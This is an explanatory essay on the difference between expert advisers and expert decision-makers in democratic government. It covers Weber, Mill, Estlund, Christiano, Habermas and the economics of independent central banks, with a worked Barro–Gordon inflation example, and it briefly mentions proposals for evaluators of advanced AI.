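# Expert advisers and expert decision-makers in government: technocratic authority, democratic accountability and the oversight of advanced AI

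## What it means to separate advice from authority

Some government experts advise officials, who then make the decision, while others make the decision themselves. The United Kingdom has a well-known example of each. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser, usually a senior scientist from a university or industry, tells ministers what the evidence shows about events such as a pandemic or a nuclear accident abroad. Ministers are free to reject the advice. The governor of the Bank of England, the country's central bank, chairs a committee of nine unelected members that sets the bank's main interest rate. When the committee raises the rate, borrowing becomes more expensive across the economy, and a prime minister who thinks the rise is a mistake cannot overrule it in ordinary times.

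The scientist is an *expert adviser*, a specialist who informs or recommends while someone else has the legal power to decide. The governor is an *expert decision-maker*, a specialist, usually unelected, with the legal power to make a binding decision. Experts get that power through *delegation*, in which a legislature or government gives another body a defined power to decide.

Governments commonly use experts both to give advice and to make decisions. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, report that most British government departments have a chief scientific adviser and that the European Commission has a group of seven. They also list the bodies to which democracies have delegated decisions: central banks, regulatory agencies and the courts, whose judges are experts in law. Politicians turn to experts because they lack the knowledge to handle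 the problems in front of them, and because a decision that appears to rest on science is easier to defend.

On this account, an expert knows far more about some field than most people do, can apply that knowledge to new problems, and has an audience that asks for it. Moore (2020) points out in *Three Models of Democratic Expertise* that the role has a built-in difficulty, because experts in government answer to both a community of peers and an employer, and the two may want different things from them.

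*Formal authority* is the legal right to decide, and *effective authority* is actual control over the outcome, whoever holds that right. A minister who signs whatever the scientists put on the desk has formal authority but very little effective authority. Experts can also lose effective authority to politicians. A central banker who cuts rates because a president has threatened dismissal still has formal authority but has given up some effective authority to the president.

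*Technocracy* is government in which specialists decide because of their expertise, either in all fields or in particular ones. In an *epistocracy*, by contrast, better-informed citizens get more votes or more power, as in the philosopher Jason Brennan's proposal that only people who pass a competence test should vote. Full technocracy hardly exists, and Moore complains that too much of the academic debate sets democracy against an imaginary regime of pure expert rule. Every complex society relies on experts, but societies differ in how they organise that reliance. Current disputes concern technocracy in particular fields within otherwise democratic states.

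### Separation in law, in practice and in principle

Someone who asks whether advice can be kept apart from authority may be asking any of three things.

One question, a legal one, is whether a statute can make one person responsible for deciding and another for advising. It can, and legislatures routinely do this. The Chief Scientific Adviser is an example.

Even when advice and authority are formally separate, the people with formal authority may only ratify what the experts have already settled. The sociologist Max Weber doubted a century ago that politicians could hold their own against trained officials. In a passage that Christensen and colleagues quote, he put the politician "in the position of a 'dilettante' facing the expert". Separation can also fail when politicians control the advice. Christensen (2021), in *Experts in Global Governance*, contrasts two accounts of experts, one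 as powerful technocrats and the other as "useful idiots". In the second, politicians pick the advice that suits them or appoint a panel for appearances. Christensen's research with Stine Hesstvedt on advisory groups found that politicians and civil servants also steer these groups less visibly, beforehand through the terms of reference and the choice of members, and afterwards by intervening in the discussion.

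During the Covid-19 pandemic, public health experts gained great influence over what governments did. But critics said the scientists who advised Boris Johnson, the British prime minister, in the spring of 2020 had paid too much attention to opinion polls and what politicians wanted. In Norway and Denmark, politicians imposed stricter lockdowns than their epidemiologists had recommended, which looks like an ordinary case of advisers advising and ministers deciding.

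If experts cannot state a technical judgement without also making a value judgement, their advice contains part of the decision. The "demarcation model" assumes that the two can be separated. *The fallacy of evidence based policy* (2016) describes the model as keeping the institutions and people who provide science apart from those who use it, in order to protect the science from political interference. The model's critics reply that nobody can separate facts from values.

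Christensen and colleagues take a middle position, and it is a useful one. In logic, they argue, the two kinds of question are distinct, because no set of facts implies by itself what anyone ought to do. In actual policy work the two run together. Governments ask expert groups for "evidence" or "mappings", and get back reports that define and rank values such as sustainability or individual rights. The American Medical Association once argued that abortion policy should be "evidence-based", as though the dispute over abortion were mainly about evidence. Still, the authors think that policy-makers would get a long way by sorting the factual questions from the evaluative ones and taking them in sequence. Once someone has settled what counts as a good result, measuring whether a policy achieves it is a fairly technical job. (Some philosophers hold that values enter even there, in the choice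 of how much evidence is enough.)

Answering yes to one of these questions does not mean the answer to the others is yes. The law may give a minister the decision even though the minister is unable to question the advice. A particular panel may fail to state the facts neutrally even if it is possible in principle to do so. And even if every expert report contained some value judgements, that would not settle what the law should be. A parliament might still want a minister to sign the decision, since voters can remove the minister.

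The law gives central banks both the expertise and the power to decide, but the usual justification for this depends on a separation in principle between politicians, who choose the goal of low inflation, and experts, who choose the means. In Britain the division is fairly clean, because the Treasury sets the inflation target and the Bank of England's committee only picks the interest rate that should meet it. The European Central Bank (ECB), which sets interest rates for the countries that use the euro, has a mandate to maintain price stability but also has discretion to define it, so its work is harder to describe as a choice of means alone. Anyone who argues that facts and values are inseparable is therefore challenging the standard defence of independent central banks, as well as scientific advisers' claims to be neutral.

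### A scale of expert power

Between the adviser whom a minister can ignore and the official whom nobody can overrule there are several intermediate arrangements. In ascending order of formal authority:

1. **Informing.** The experts report what is known and what the options are. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a United Nations body, assesses research on climate change, its consequences and the possible responses. It does not tell governments which response to choose.
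2. **Recommending.** The experts say what they think the government should do. The Scandinavian countries have long appointed temporary commissions to study a problem and propose a solution before the government drafts a policy. Academics often sit on them with civil servants and interest groups. Their proposals can carry considerable weight, but they bind nobody.
3. **Advice that officials must answer in public.** The Climate Change Committee, a British body of scientists and economists, recommends the legal limit on the country's emissions for each five-year period. Ministers may set a different limit, but under the Climate Change Act 2008 they must then publish their reasons.
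4. **A veto.** The experts can stop something that others have proposed. Nobody may run a commercial nuclear power station in the United States without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. If the commission refuses one, the reactor stays off. It cannot order a company to build a reactor.
5. **A decision open to override.** The experts decide, and elected officials keep a power to set the decision aside, usually openly and with reasons. The Bank of England belongs on this rung. The Bank of England Act 1998 lets the Treasury give the Bank directions on monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances, by an order that goes before Parliament.
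6. **A final decision.** No elected official can set the decision aside. The European Union's treaties forbid governments to instruct the ECB, and to end that independence the member states would have to agree unanimously to change the treaties. Judges can still rule on whether the ECB has stayed within its powers.

The important distinction is between requiring officials to answer expert advice and giving experts a veto. An official who only has to answer the experts can lawfully go ahead despite their objections, though with some embarrassment. When experts have a veto, their decision stands unless someone with a special power overrides it. Proposals made in 2026 for overseeing advanced AI differ on this point. Some would have technical evaluators report on a model, while others would make their findings binding grounds for stopping it.

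The scale ranks only legal powers, and actual influence may follow a different order. A recommendation that no minister dares to refuse may have more effect than a veto that a timid regulator never uses. Overriding a decision can also be so politically damaging that the decision is final in practice. The form of a power matters too. A veto lets experts prevent a harmful project but not bring about a good one, and a body with that power may pay more attention to the harms it would be blamed for allowing than to the benefits it delays.

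### Habermas's three models

The scale does not cover how experts and politicians should work together, whichever of them makes the final decision. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026) described three ways they might do so in an essay that *Habermas' Models of Decisionism, Technocracy and Pragmatism in Times of Governance* (Sager, 2007) dates to 1963.

In the *decisionist* model, politicians choose the ends, and experts supply the facts and suggest the means. The Chief Scientific Adviser's post fits it well. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* explains that the model assumes values are subjective and conflicting, and that no argument could bring people to agree on them, so somebody has to choose.

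In the *technocratic* model, politics no longer involves choosing ends. Its premise is that everyone needs economic growth, stability and security, and that experts know how to achieve them, so politicians only have to find the right advice and follow it. The German sociologist Helmut Schelsky argued in 1961 that technically advanced societies were heading this way. He thought that the more complex a society became, the more its problems would determine their own solutions, which only technical experts could identify. Habermas objected that this takes for granted what people ought to argue about, such as what kind of growth they want and why.

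Habermas objected that neither model gives public debate a role, because one treats people's values as fixed and the other treats the goals as given. His *pragmatist* model, which draws on the American philosopher John Dewey, starts from the claim that nobody can fully separate the purely technical part of a political question from the rest. Experts, politicians and the public therefore have to keep consulting one another. What people want shapes what the experts investigate, and the findings can lead people to want something different.

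Decisionists think facts and values can be separated in principle, while pragmatists think they can't. Technocrats think the two could be separated, but that few questions of value are left to separate out. Christensen and colleagues find the pragmatist model attractive but note that it leaves unclear what experts are responsible for and how anyone can hold them to account. If a scientist and a minister work out a policy together and it fails, voters may not know whom to blame.

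Sager treated the models as descriptions that could fit some governments and not others, and looked for them in the alcohol-prevention policies of Switzerland's cantons, its member states. A written survey suggested that policies were broadest and best designed where administrators dominated. Cantons delivered more where either scientists or politicians had a strong influence. The best combination overall was a dominant administration with close ties to scientists. An exploratory study of one policy field in one country cannot rank the models in general, but it suggests that evidence can help decide between them and that places under the same national constitution can follow different models.

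Scholars have moved towards the pragmatist side. Pichler, König and colleagues (2026), in *Science, Policy, and Advice. Lasting Tensions in a Symbiotic Relationship*, report that until the early 2000s the prevailing view was that science neutrally provided facts and policy used them, and that research since then has stressed how the two interact. Not all governments have followed. Christensen and colleagues observe that the European Union set up its Science Advice Mechanism with the aim of separating facts from values, and they count it among the well-regarded arrangements for science advice.

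### The positions in dispute

People hold four positions on how much power experts should have. The first group would keep experts as advisers and leave binding decisions to people whom voters can remove. The second, supporters of delegation, would let experts make the decisions in chosen fields. A third group thinks that advising cannot be kept separate from deciding, and a fourth would have citizens scrutinize experts in either role. The groups disagree about whether advisers end up deciding, whether independent experts decide better than politicians do, and whether anyone can hold unelected decision-makers to account. Holding them to account means making them explain their decisions to a body that can question them and impose consequences.

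## The case for keeping experts as advisers

People who want experts to remain advisers usually accept that experts know more. They think that citizens and their representatives should choose the government's aims, that specialists should explain how to achieve them and what the trade-offs are, and that someone voters can remove should make the final decision. In a public lecture on experts and politics, Lane (2024) describes the task as finding out how expertise can "inform democratic judgment without usurping it".

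### Weber and Laski

Max Weber doubted that politicians could stand up to trained officials, but he still thought that politicians should lead. His lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, published in 1919, gave the two groups opposite codes of honour. An official who thinks an order is wrong should object to it. If the minister insists, the official should carry it out as conscientiously as if he agreed, because the state would fall apart without that discipline. A political leader's honour lies in taking personal responsibility for what he does, which he may not refuse or pass to somebody else.

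Weber concluded that good officials make poor politicians, because they have learned to administer impartially and set their own convictions aside, while a political leader has to take a stand and fight for it. He thought imperial Germany had repeatedly made the mistake of putting career officials in its leading positions.

Weber's argument is about who answers for a decision, and he admitted that this person seldom knows the most about it. In the Prussian education ministry, the senior specialists were "infinitely better informed" about technical problems than their chief, and in routine business a head of division had more power than the minister. He said the same was true in England. The minister's job was to assess the specialists' proposals and give them political direction. Weber compared a people governed by expert officials to shareholders, who own a company but have little influence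 on how its managers run it.

On Weber's own account, officials already had effective authority over routine matters. The minister still matters because voters, who cannot follow the thousands of decisions a department makes, can remove a government that has let the department run badly. Weber's two types also leave out modern independent regulators, who take no orders on individual decisions and never stand for election. If they are to have power, there must be another way to hold them accountable for it.

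The British political theorist Harold Laski had a different reason for keeping experts out of command. In his 1931 essay "The Limitations of the Expert", he argued that the concentration that makes someone an expert also harms their judgement outside their field. In passages quoted in Administrative Law Matters' *Harold Laski on Experts and Expertise*, he writes that the expert "dislikes the appearance of novel views", closes ranks with colleagues and thinks less flexibly at the edges of the field. Governing mostly consists of weighing one field against another. An epidemiologist can estimate how many infections a school closure would prevent, but comparing those infections with the lost schooling takes knowledge from other fields and a view about which matters more.

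Laski thought that experts had no advantage on questions of value. Joseph Davis's *Invaluable Servants, Impossible Masters* (The New Atlantis, 2022) quotes his remark that an expert's judgements, once they go beyond pure fact, carry "a scheme of values which has no special validity about it". Laski wanted statesmen to make policy by combining what the various experts supplied. He also thought that people do better with conclusions they have been persuaded of than with ones they must take on authority, and that experts tend to be impatient with explaining themselves.

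Laski offered observations without data, and Administrative Law Matters finds some of them hyperbolic. Later research supports a few. Holst (2023), in *Worries About Philosopher Experts*, lists among the known problems that experts frame questions to fit their own discipline and may not understand how politics works. But politicians have narrow backgrounds and group loyalties too, and Holst notes that experts, like everyone else, rely on misleading mental shortcuts. Laski's warning was also about the specialist in "supreme command of a situation", so it has less force against a committee that draws on several fields and decides one question, such as the interest rate.

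### Christiano's division of labour

The American philosopher Thomas Christiano has tried to show in detail how citizens could direct a government without mastering policy. His *Rational deliberation among experts and citizens* (2012) starts from a problem that the economist Anthony Downs posed in 1957. A single vote almost never changes an election, so a self-interested voter has no reason to study tax law. Christiano thinks even public-spirited voters would struggle to understand policy, because doing so is a full-time job and they already have jobs and families.

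His answer is to have citizens choose the society's basic aims, which is the part of the work they are able to do. He means what people value for its own sake, the trade-offs among those things, and any limits on what the state may do in pursuing them. Parties offer packages of aims, and voters choose among them. Legislators then bargain until they have a majority, and officials turn the resulting laws into working policies. Specialists in universities, parties, interest groups and government study which policies would achieve the aims and what drawbacks each would have. Economists, for example, can estimate whether a higher minimum wage raises unemployment, and by how much. Voters and the people they elect should decide whether better pay for some workers is worth fewer jobs for others.

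Christiano gives two reasons for letting citizens choose the aims of policy and leaving technical questions to experts. First, ordinary life teaches people a good deal about values and their own interests, but very little about labour economics. Second, people's backgrounds shape their choice of aims much more than they shape scientific theories, so a citizen loses more by being left out of the choice of aims.

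The arrangement can fail if officials pursue their own aims, which economists call a principal–agent problem, or if lay decision-makers ignore the best available knowledge. Christiano names four mechanisms that could help with both: solidarity, overlapping understanding, competition and sanctions. By solidarity he means that people who share a background or an outlook will willingly pursue each other's aims, as when a party's economists want what its voters want. The expert community should also screen out theories that lack substantial support among specialists and leave politicians free to choose among the rest. Christiano claims only that a democracy can work this way, and he says the evidence even for that is incomplete.

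Jason Brennan, who would let only competent citizens vote, doubts that the division solves the problem. In *Values Only Voting* (Bleeding Heart Libertarians, 2017), he credits Christiano with admitting how little voters know about means, but thinks that bad voters still produce bad government. His objection has some force, because voters choose between candidates and parties, each with a programme, and cannot vote for an aim alone. A voter who wants less poverty needs some idea of which party's plan would reduce it. Christiano also wants citizens to judge afterwards whether the government pursued their aims, which takes some of the same knowledge, so he has to rely on experts, parties and interest groups to watch the government and tell voters what they find.

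Christiano's principle is also looser than the rule that experts should only advise. If citizens stay in control by choosing the aims, a legislature could let specialists make binding choices about means, and citizens would still be in control as long as the specialists were faithful to those aims. (Philosophers who write about *inductive risk*, the risk of accepting a false finding or rejecting a true one, would reply that values enter the choice of means as well.)

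### Estlund's argument against rule by those who know

The American philosopher David Estlund denies that knowledge gives anyone a right to rule. His target is epistocracy, and Estlund (2003), in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, begins by granting his opponents a good deal. In outline, the argument he went on to develop in his book *Democratic Authority* (2008) is this:

1. Some political decisions are better than others, and some people know better than others which ones they are.
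2. It does not follow that those people may rule. Estlund calls the belief that it does the "expert/boss fallacy".
3. Nobody has authority over another person without a justification that all qualified points of view could accept.
4. People with qualified points of view disagree about who the experts are.
5. So nobody may rule on the ground of knowing better.

A sceptic might reject step 1 by arguing that every political decision has a moral side and that there are no moral experts. That would not weaken Estlund's position, because if nobody knows better, there is no case for epistocracy.

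On step 2, Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* uses the example of a doctor. A patient has good reason to defer to medical expertise, but the doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. This is logically correct, but it shows only that a defender of expert rule needs a further premise. Brennan's *The Right to a Competent Electorate* provides one by arguing that citizens have a right to have any political power over them exercised competently. On his view, letting incompetent people vote wrongs everyone who is bound by the result.

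Most of the dispute is over step 3. "Qualified" means something close to "reasonable", and Estlund chose the word because it commits him to less. One objection is that majority rule would fail the same test, because those who lose a vote have to obey those who win it. Estlund's answer, which Landa and Pevnick (2019) quote, is that democracy does involve some people ruling others, but epistocracy adds an "invidious" comparison. Epistocracy ranks some citizens above others as judges of what everyone should do, and those ranked lower are owed a justification.

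Brennan concedes that epistocracy seems to fail Estlund's test of being acceptable to all qualified views, but he still prefers it because he thinks universal suffrage is more unjust. The main question is whether every government must pass this test, or whether acceptability is one consideration to weigh against the quality of a government's decisions. Estlund's argument depends on the first view, so a reader who is unsure about it has reason to be unsure about his conclusion.

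One can resist expert rule without relying on step 3. Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that the only plausible reason for obeying experts is that obedience makes up for a person's own unreliable judgement. It cannot do so if the person's judgement about which experts to obey is similarly unreliable. For example, a voter who cannot tell good economic policy from bad may be no better at telling a good economist from a bad one.

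The strength of step 4 depends on the field. Holst and Molander, in *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise*, reply to Estlund and others that the line between experts and laypeople exists even if it is blurred. Few reasonable people doubt that an epidemiologist knows more than they do about how a virus spreads, but reasonable people would disagree about who is wise enough to run a country. Estlund also raises what critics call the demographic objection: an educated group might share biases, of class or race for instance, that cancel out the benefits of its education. Both the disagreement and the possible biases are strong objections to a general right of the knowledgeable to rule, but much weaker objections to a claim to expertise in one technical subject.

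None of this rules out limited delegation that an elected legislature can take back. The Bank of England's committee sets interest rates because Parliament gave it that job in an Act. Its members are appointed for their knowledge, but their authority comes from the Act, so the arrangement doesn't assume that expertise confers a right to rule. A citizen who thinks economists know nothing can still accept that an elected parliament assigned the task and can reassign it.

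This is rather like a patient's consent to surgery, except that, as Estlund points out, most people never consented to be governed. The committee's authority can be no better founded than Parliament's. Landa and Pevnick go further and argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself produces a form of rule by the more knowledgeable. They argue that neither the disagreement about who the experts are nor the demographic objection counts against this form of rule.

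This defence of delegation weakens as the power grows broader or harder to recover. Only a unanimous treaty change can end the European Central Bank's independence, so a voter in one country who objects has no practical way to take the power back. Where an ordinary statute delegates the power, though, Estlund's argument does not show that experts should only advise. People who want to limit experts to advice in those cases have to rely on Weber's point about responsibility or Laski's about judgement.

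### Mill's drafting commission

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill proposed that experts should do more than advise but should not have the power to make law. He argued that a large assembly is no better at drafting laws than at running a department, because every clause has to fit the rest of the bill and all existing law. When hundreds of members go through a bill clause by clause, they drop provisions that the rest depends on and insert others to please a private interest or one stubborn colleague.

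Mill wanted a Commission of legislation, no larger than a cabinet, to draft the laws. Parliament could pass a bill, reject it or send it back for reconsideration, but could not alter it. The Crown would appoint the commissioners for five-year terms. Both Houses together could order them to draft a law for a particular purpose, and commissioners who objected had to comply or resign. The Houses could have commissioners removed for misconduct or for refusing to draft. Mill described the Commission as supplying the "element of intelligence" in a law and Parliament the element of "will". He expected Parliament to keep its right to amend bills but gradually stop using it, as monarchs had stopped using the royal veto.

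He thought this would leave the assembly with the work it was good at: making ministers explain themselves in public, dismissing them, and airing every grievance and opinion in the country. He believed it suited this work because its members were a fair sample of the nation and not a selection of its best minds.

Mill's commissioners have little more formal power than advisers, since they can neither enact a law nor block one, but their control of the text gives them more influence than that suggests. Suppose the law allows factories to emit 100 units of a pollutant, most members of parliament would prefer 50, and the commissioners would prefer 10. If the commissioners send up a bill that sets the limit at 10, members who must accept or reject it as written have reason to pass it, because 10 is 40 units from the limit they want and the existing limit is 50 units away.

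As a safeguard, Mill would let Parliament return the bill to the commission with an instruction to set the limit at 50. This works when members know what they want and both Houses agree on it. It works less well on technical details that members do not understand, which are the reason for having a commission.

### Objections to leaving the decision with politicians

Ministers may be unable to tell good advice from bad. Holst and Molander review the tests that the philosopher Alvin Goldman suggests for a layperson faced with two experts who disagree. The layperson can ask which expert argues better, which has more support from other specialists, which has the better track record, and whether either has a stake in the answer. All of these tests can mislead. A poor expert may be a fluent speaker, and agreement among specialists means little if they have copied one another. Judging a track record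 may itself take expertise.

Defenders of the advisory role can reply that letting experts decide does not remove the problem, because some layperson still has to choose the experts. Holst and Molander add that every modern democracy depends on experts anyway, so it makes sense to design institutions that keep them honest. This is a good reply, but it does not fully answer the objection, because a government appoints a central banker only once every several years and has time to look into the candidate's career, while a minister may have to judge technical advice every week.

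Another complaint is that advice lets politicians avoid responsibility for their decisions. Holst reports that the token panels and hand-picked advisers Christensen described are common even in well-run democracies. Davis thinks that political leaders in the Covid-19 pandemic gave up their proper role by presenting policies as something "the science" required. By Weber's standard, these leaders failed at their job, since a politician may not transfer responsibility to an adviser. Governments can make avoiding responsibility harder by publishing the advice with the minister's reasons. Delegation makes it even easier, because the minister can blame an independent agency, though supporters can fairly say that if experts are making the decision anyway, it is more honest to give it to them openly.

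Politicians can also ignore sound advice, sometimes without meaning to. *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter in *Advice and Dissent*, describes a 1960 NASA report on plans for a supersonic airliner. The report stressed that the engines should be as quiet as possible at takeoff and landing, but officials had forgotten this by the time they chose the engines. The chapter recommends continuous technical review of important programmes. A duty to answer advice in public, like the one British ministers have towards the Climate Change Committee, would also guard against forgetting.

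A minister who has a duty to answer expert advice can still read it, understand it and decide to go against it. Peter, in *Democracy or Decision-Making by Experts?*, thinks that ignoring expertise can do great harm and can even damage the equal freedom that democracy is meant to protect, for example when a decision violates the rights of a minority. In her view, whether to decide democratically should depend on the problem, and the case for doing so is strong where experts disagree, as they do on many complex policies. She thinks democracy is more likely to be out of place where the expertise exists, some authority can be trusted to act on it and a mistake would do great harm.

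Defenders of the advisory role can question whether all of those conditions are often met, and in particular whether anyone can know in advance that an authority deserves such trust. Irreversible mistakes are a harder case for the advisory view, because it relies on voters being able to remove a minister who decides badly, which they can do only after the damage is done.

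## The case for giving experts the decision

Supporters of delegation argue that experts know more than politicians, that technical decisions need speed and consistency, and that elected officials cannot make believable promises about policies whose benefits come late. People often treat these as one argument, but only the third is a reason for a government that already has good advisers to give up the decision too.

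### Knowledge and speed

Plato compared governing to steering a ship, which is a job for a skilled navigator. *Technocracy and democracy as spheres of justice in public policy* (Gilley, 2016) works through a modern case, Singapore's decision in 2005 to allow casinos. About half the people at a public forum had opposed them outright. Gilley estimates that the casinos added about $1.5 billion to the economy in 2015 and, at worst, created 27,000 problem gamblers. The decision would have been a mistake only if each of those gamblers cost society more than $55,000 a year, and the usual estimates run from about $1,000 to $10,000. Someone who cares much more about social harm than about income could still object, but the calculation shows how much extra weight they would have to give to social harm.

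A cabinet can read such a calculation as easily as an independent board can. In *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review, the former central banker Paul Tucker writes that expertise is necessary, but that a government could have a body of experts publish its advice and leave the decision with politicians. Ministers may misjudge the advice, but the natural remedy is a duty to publish it and respond to it. The philosopher Michael Walzer, whom Gilley cites, made the more basic objection to Plato that a navigator's skill has no bearing on where the passengers want to go.

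Speed and consistency are good reasons for ministers not to decide every case themselves. A minister who had to approve every new medicine would cause long delays, and the next minister might treat similar medicines differently. But the officials who decide instead can still take orders from a minister. Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, gives the example of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which sets technical standards for air pollution even though the president has day-to-day leverage over it. He accepts that fairness can justify keeping politicians out of rulings on individual cases, but not that it justifies letting an independent body write the rules.

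### Why a promise of low inflation fails

The argument about promises comes from *Rules Rather than Discretion*, by the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody built houses. It announces that it will not pay for dams, but once families have built there, its best choice is to protect them. Families foresee this, so they build, and the army's engineers put up the dams. This would happen even if an adviser told the government the right thing to do at every stage.

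People act today on what they expect the government to do later, and when the time comes, the government has no reason to do what it said. This problem arises in Kydland and Prescott's model even though the policymaker takes the whole future into account and wants what the public wants.

They applied the same reasoning to inflation, and Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, developed it. A simplified version goes as follows. Workers and firms agree wages in advance, on the basis of the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, firms hire more people, and output rises for a while:

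y = y* + (π − πᵉ)

Here y is output, y* is its normal level, π is inflation and πᵉ is the inflation people expected. Only surprise inflation raises output.

The policymaker wants inflation close to a target, π*. The policymaker also wants output to be higher than normal by an amount k, because taxes and other distortions keep normal output below the level society would like. So the policymaker minimises this loss:

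(π − π*)² + λ(y − y* − k)²

The number λ is the weight on output relative to inflation. Because people have already agreed their wages, the policymaker treats πᵉ as fixed. Substituting the first equation into the second and setting the derivative with respect to π to zero gives the policymaker's best choice:

π = (π* + λπᵉ + λk) / (1 + λ)

People understand how the policymaker decides, so they expect the inflation they will get. Setting πᵉ equal to π gives:

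π = π* + λk

Nobody is surprised, so output is still y*, but inflation ends up above the target by λk.

Suppose the target is 2%, the policymaker wants output 2% above normal, and λ is 1.5. If people believe a promise of 2% inflation, the policymaker does best by choosing 3.2%, which raises output by 1.2%. People know this, so they do not believe the promise. They would not believe a promise of 3.2% either, because the policymaker's best response would then be 3.9%. The policymaker has no reason to exceed expectations once people expect 5%, so people expect 5% inflation and the policymaker chooses it.

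| | Inflation | Output above normal | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| People believe the promise and the policymaker breaks it | 3.2% | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| People believe the promise and the policymaker keeps it | 2% | 0 | 6 |
| People do not believe the promise | 5% | 0 | 15 |

Barro and Gordon find the same order in their version. Breaking a promise that people believe gives the best result, but the temptation to break it leads to the worst.

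Suppose a minister has an excellent adviser who recommends 2% inflation every year. The minister can agree with the whole analysis and still do better by choosing 3.2% once wages are fixed. People know this, so they expect 5% with or without the adviser. Advice is not enough, because the minister already knows what to do and people still cannot rely on the minister to do it.

A politician might keep the promise to protect a reputation. Barro and Gordon suppose that after a broken promise people expect high inflation for one period and then trust the government again. With the figures above, breaking the promise brings a gain of 3.6 now and a loss of 9 a year later, so a policymaker who gives next year more than 40% of the weight of this year will keep it. A minister with an election in six months may well give next year less than that. (In Barro and Gordon's own version, the gain and the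 later loss are equal, so a promise of ideal policy fails if the policymaker discounts the future at all.) Short political horizons therefore weaken a remedy that needs no new institution, although they do not create the underlying problem.

### Rogoff's inflation-averse banker

Governments could instead set monetary policy by a rule. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be?*, point out that Barro and Gordon's argument supports this approach, and that a country with such a rule would need only technicians to apply it. But it is hard to write a rule that covers every shock to the economy. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposes keeping the flexibility to respond to shocks and giving it to a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

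Suppose the banker's λ is 0.25 instead of 1.5. Inflation is then 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 2.5%, and output is still at its normal level. The loss, measured with society's λ of 1.5, falls from 15 to 6.25, almost as low as it would be if the promise were kept.

People who delegate usually choose someone who shares their aims, a pattern that political scientists call the ally principle. Here, though, the government gains by choosing someone whose aims differ from its own. Gilardi (2007) adds that this person must not be prone to the same changes of mind as the government, and that the government must be unable to influence the decisions. If a central banker takes orders from the minister, the government gains no more than it would from an adviser.

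The banker in this model does not need to know more economics than the minister. An amateur who disliked inflation as much as the banker does would lower average inflation just as far. The model is therefore an argument for independence, and expertise matters only because someone has to judge how the economy is doing and how to respond to shocks.

Rogoff also identified a drawback, that the banker does less to protect jobs when a shock hits. Suppose a jump in oil prices would cut output by 2% after people have agreed their wages. A policymaker with a λ of 1.5 lets inflation rise by 1.2 percentage points, which limits the fall in output to 0.8%. Rogoff's banker lets inflation rise by only 0.4 points, and output falls by 1.6%.

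For this reason Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation. In the example, the banker with a λ of 0.25 serves society better than one who shares society's preferences, unless shocks are very large, with a standard deviation above about 4.7% of output. The same banker does better than one who ignores output if the standard deviation is above about 0.7%. Debelle and Fischer conclude that a central bank can be too independent. They cite a refinement by the economist Susanne Lohmann, who would let the government overrule the banker at some loss to itself. The banker then responds proportionately more to large shocks than to small ones.

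The result also depends on what the rest of the government does. *Rogoff Revisited* (Hughes Hallett, Libich and Stehlík, 2007) shows that when the government actively uses taxes and spending, appointing a conservative banker can raise average inflation. The model alone cannot show that independent central banks have lowered inflation in practice, which has to be tested with data.

### From central banks to regulators and taxes

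The political scientist Giandomenico Majone extended the argument to regulation. In *Temporal Consistency and Policy Credibility* (1996), he argued that democracies need "non-majoritarian" institutions, meaning bodies that exercise public power without answering directly to voters or their representatives. For example, a government that sells its telephone network may want private firms to lay new cables. Once the cables are laid, the government can please voters by forcing prices below what the firms need to recover their costs. Investors who foresee this will stay away. They have more reason to expect their money back if an independent regulator sets the prices.

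In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), Majone contrasted an older kind of state, with centralised administration and policy-making, with one that delegates extensive powers to agencies and courts. He recognised that this change raised new problems of democratic legitimacy. His main limit on delegation was that elected majorities should keep decisions about redistribution, which make some people better off at the expense of others.

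Alan Blinder, an American economist, went further. He had served on President Clinton's Council of Economic Advisers before becoming vice chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. He recalled that White House discussions soon moved from a policy's merits to interest groups and the "message", while people at the Federal Reserve argued about the merits. In his 1997 essay *Is Government Too Political?*, he gave three reasons for the bank's independence. Monetary policy is somewhat technical, though he thought this was the least important reason. It also takes a long time to work. And fighting inflation hurts well before it helps, so politicians facing an election are tempted to put it off.

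He then noticed that all of this applied to much else that governments do, including health, environmental and tax policy. He sketched an independent federal tax authority whose members the president would appoint for fixed terms and could remove only for cause. Congress would set the goals, such as whether to tax income or consumption and how much to redistribute. The authority would either settle the details itself or design a package for Congress to accept or reject as a whole. Congress had already used this kind of vote to close military bases, after its members had fought for years over which ones to close.

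Blinder offered the tax authority as an illustration but did not recommend it. He admitted that the evidence on policy questions is rarely conclusive and that technocrats have political views that affect their judgement. He also saw a dilemma. Interest groups do the most damage where a policy helps or hurts particular groups, which is a reason for giving those policies to experts. But the same policies depend most on judgements about who should win and lose.

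Nearly three decades later, in an article for the IMF (2026), Blinder complained that political advisers often look no further ahead than the evening news. But he thought that persuading politicians to take a longer view "may not be hopeless", and he urged economists to pay more attention to fairness and less to efficiency. If politicians can be persuaded, there is less need to delegate decisions to experts. His point about fairness also makes tax policy look less suitable for experts to decide.

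### Tucker's tests

Tucker's reply to Blinder is that promises are a problem in every part of government, so if that were enough to justify delegation, independent agencies could end up running almost everything. In his book *Unelected Power* he therefore sets further conditions, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints. After wide public debate, a legislature may give a power to an independent agency only if:

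1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are reasonably stable and concern a major social cost;
3. the government has trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy;
4. the agency's tools can be expected to work, and there are experts outside the agency who can judge it;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about distribution or society's values, or shift political power;
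6. the legislature is able to oversee the agency and to judge whether the arrangement is working;
7. society can give the agency's leaders enough esteem that they want to be known for meeting the goal.

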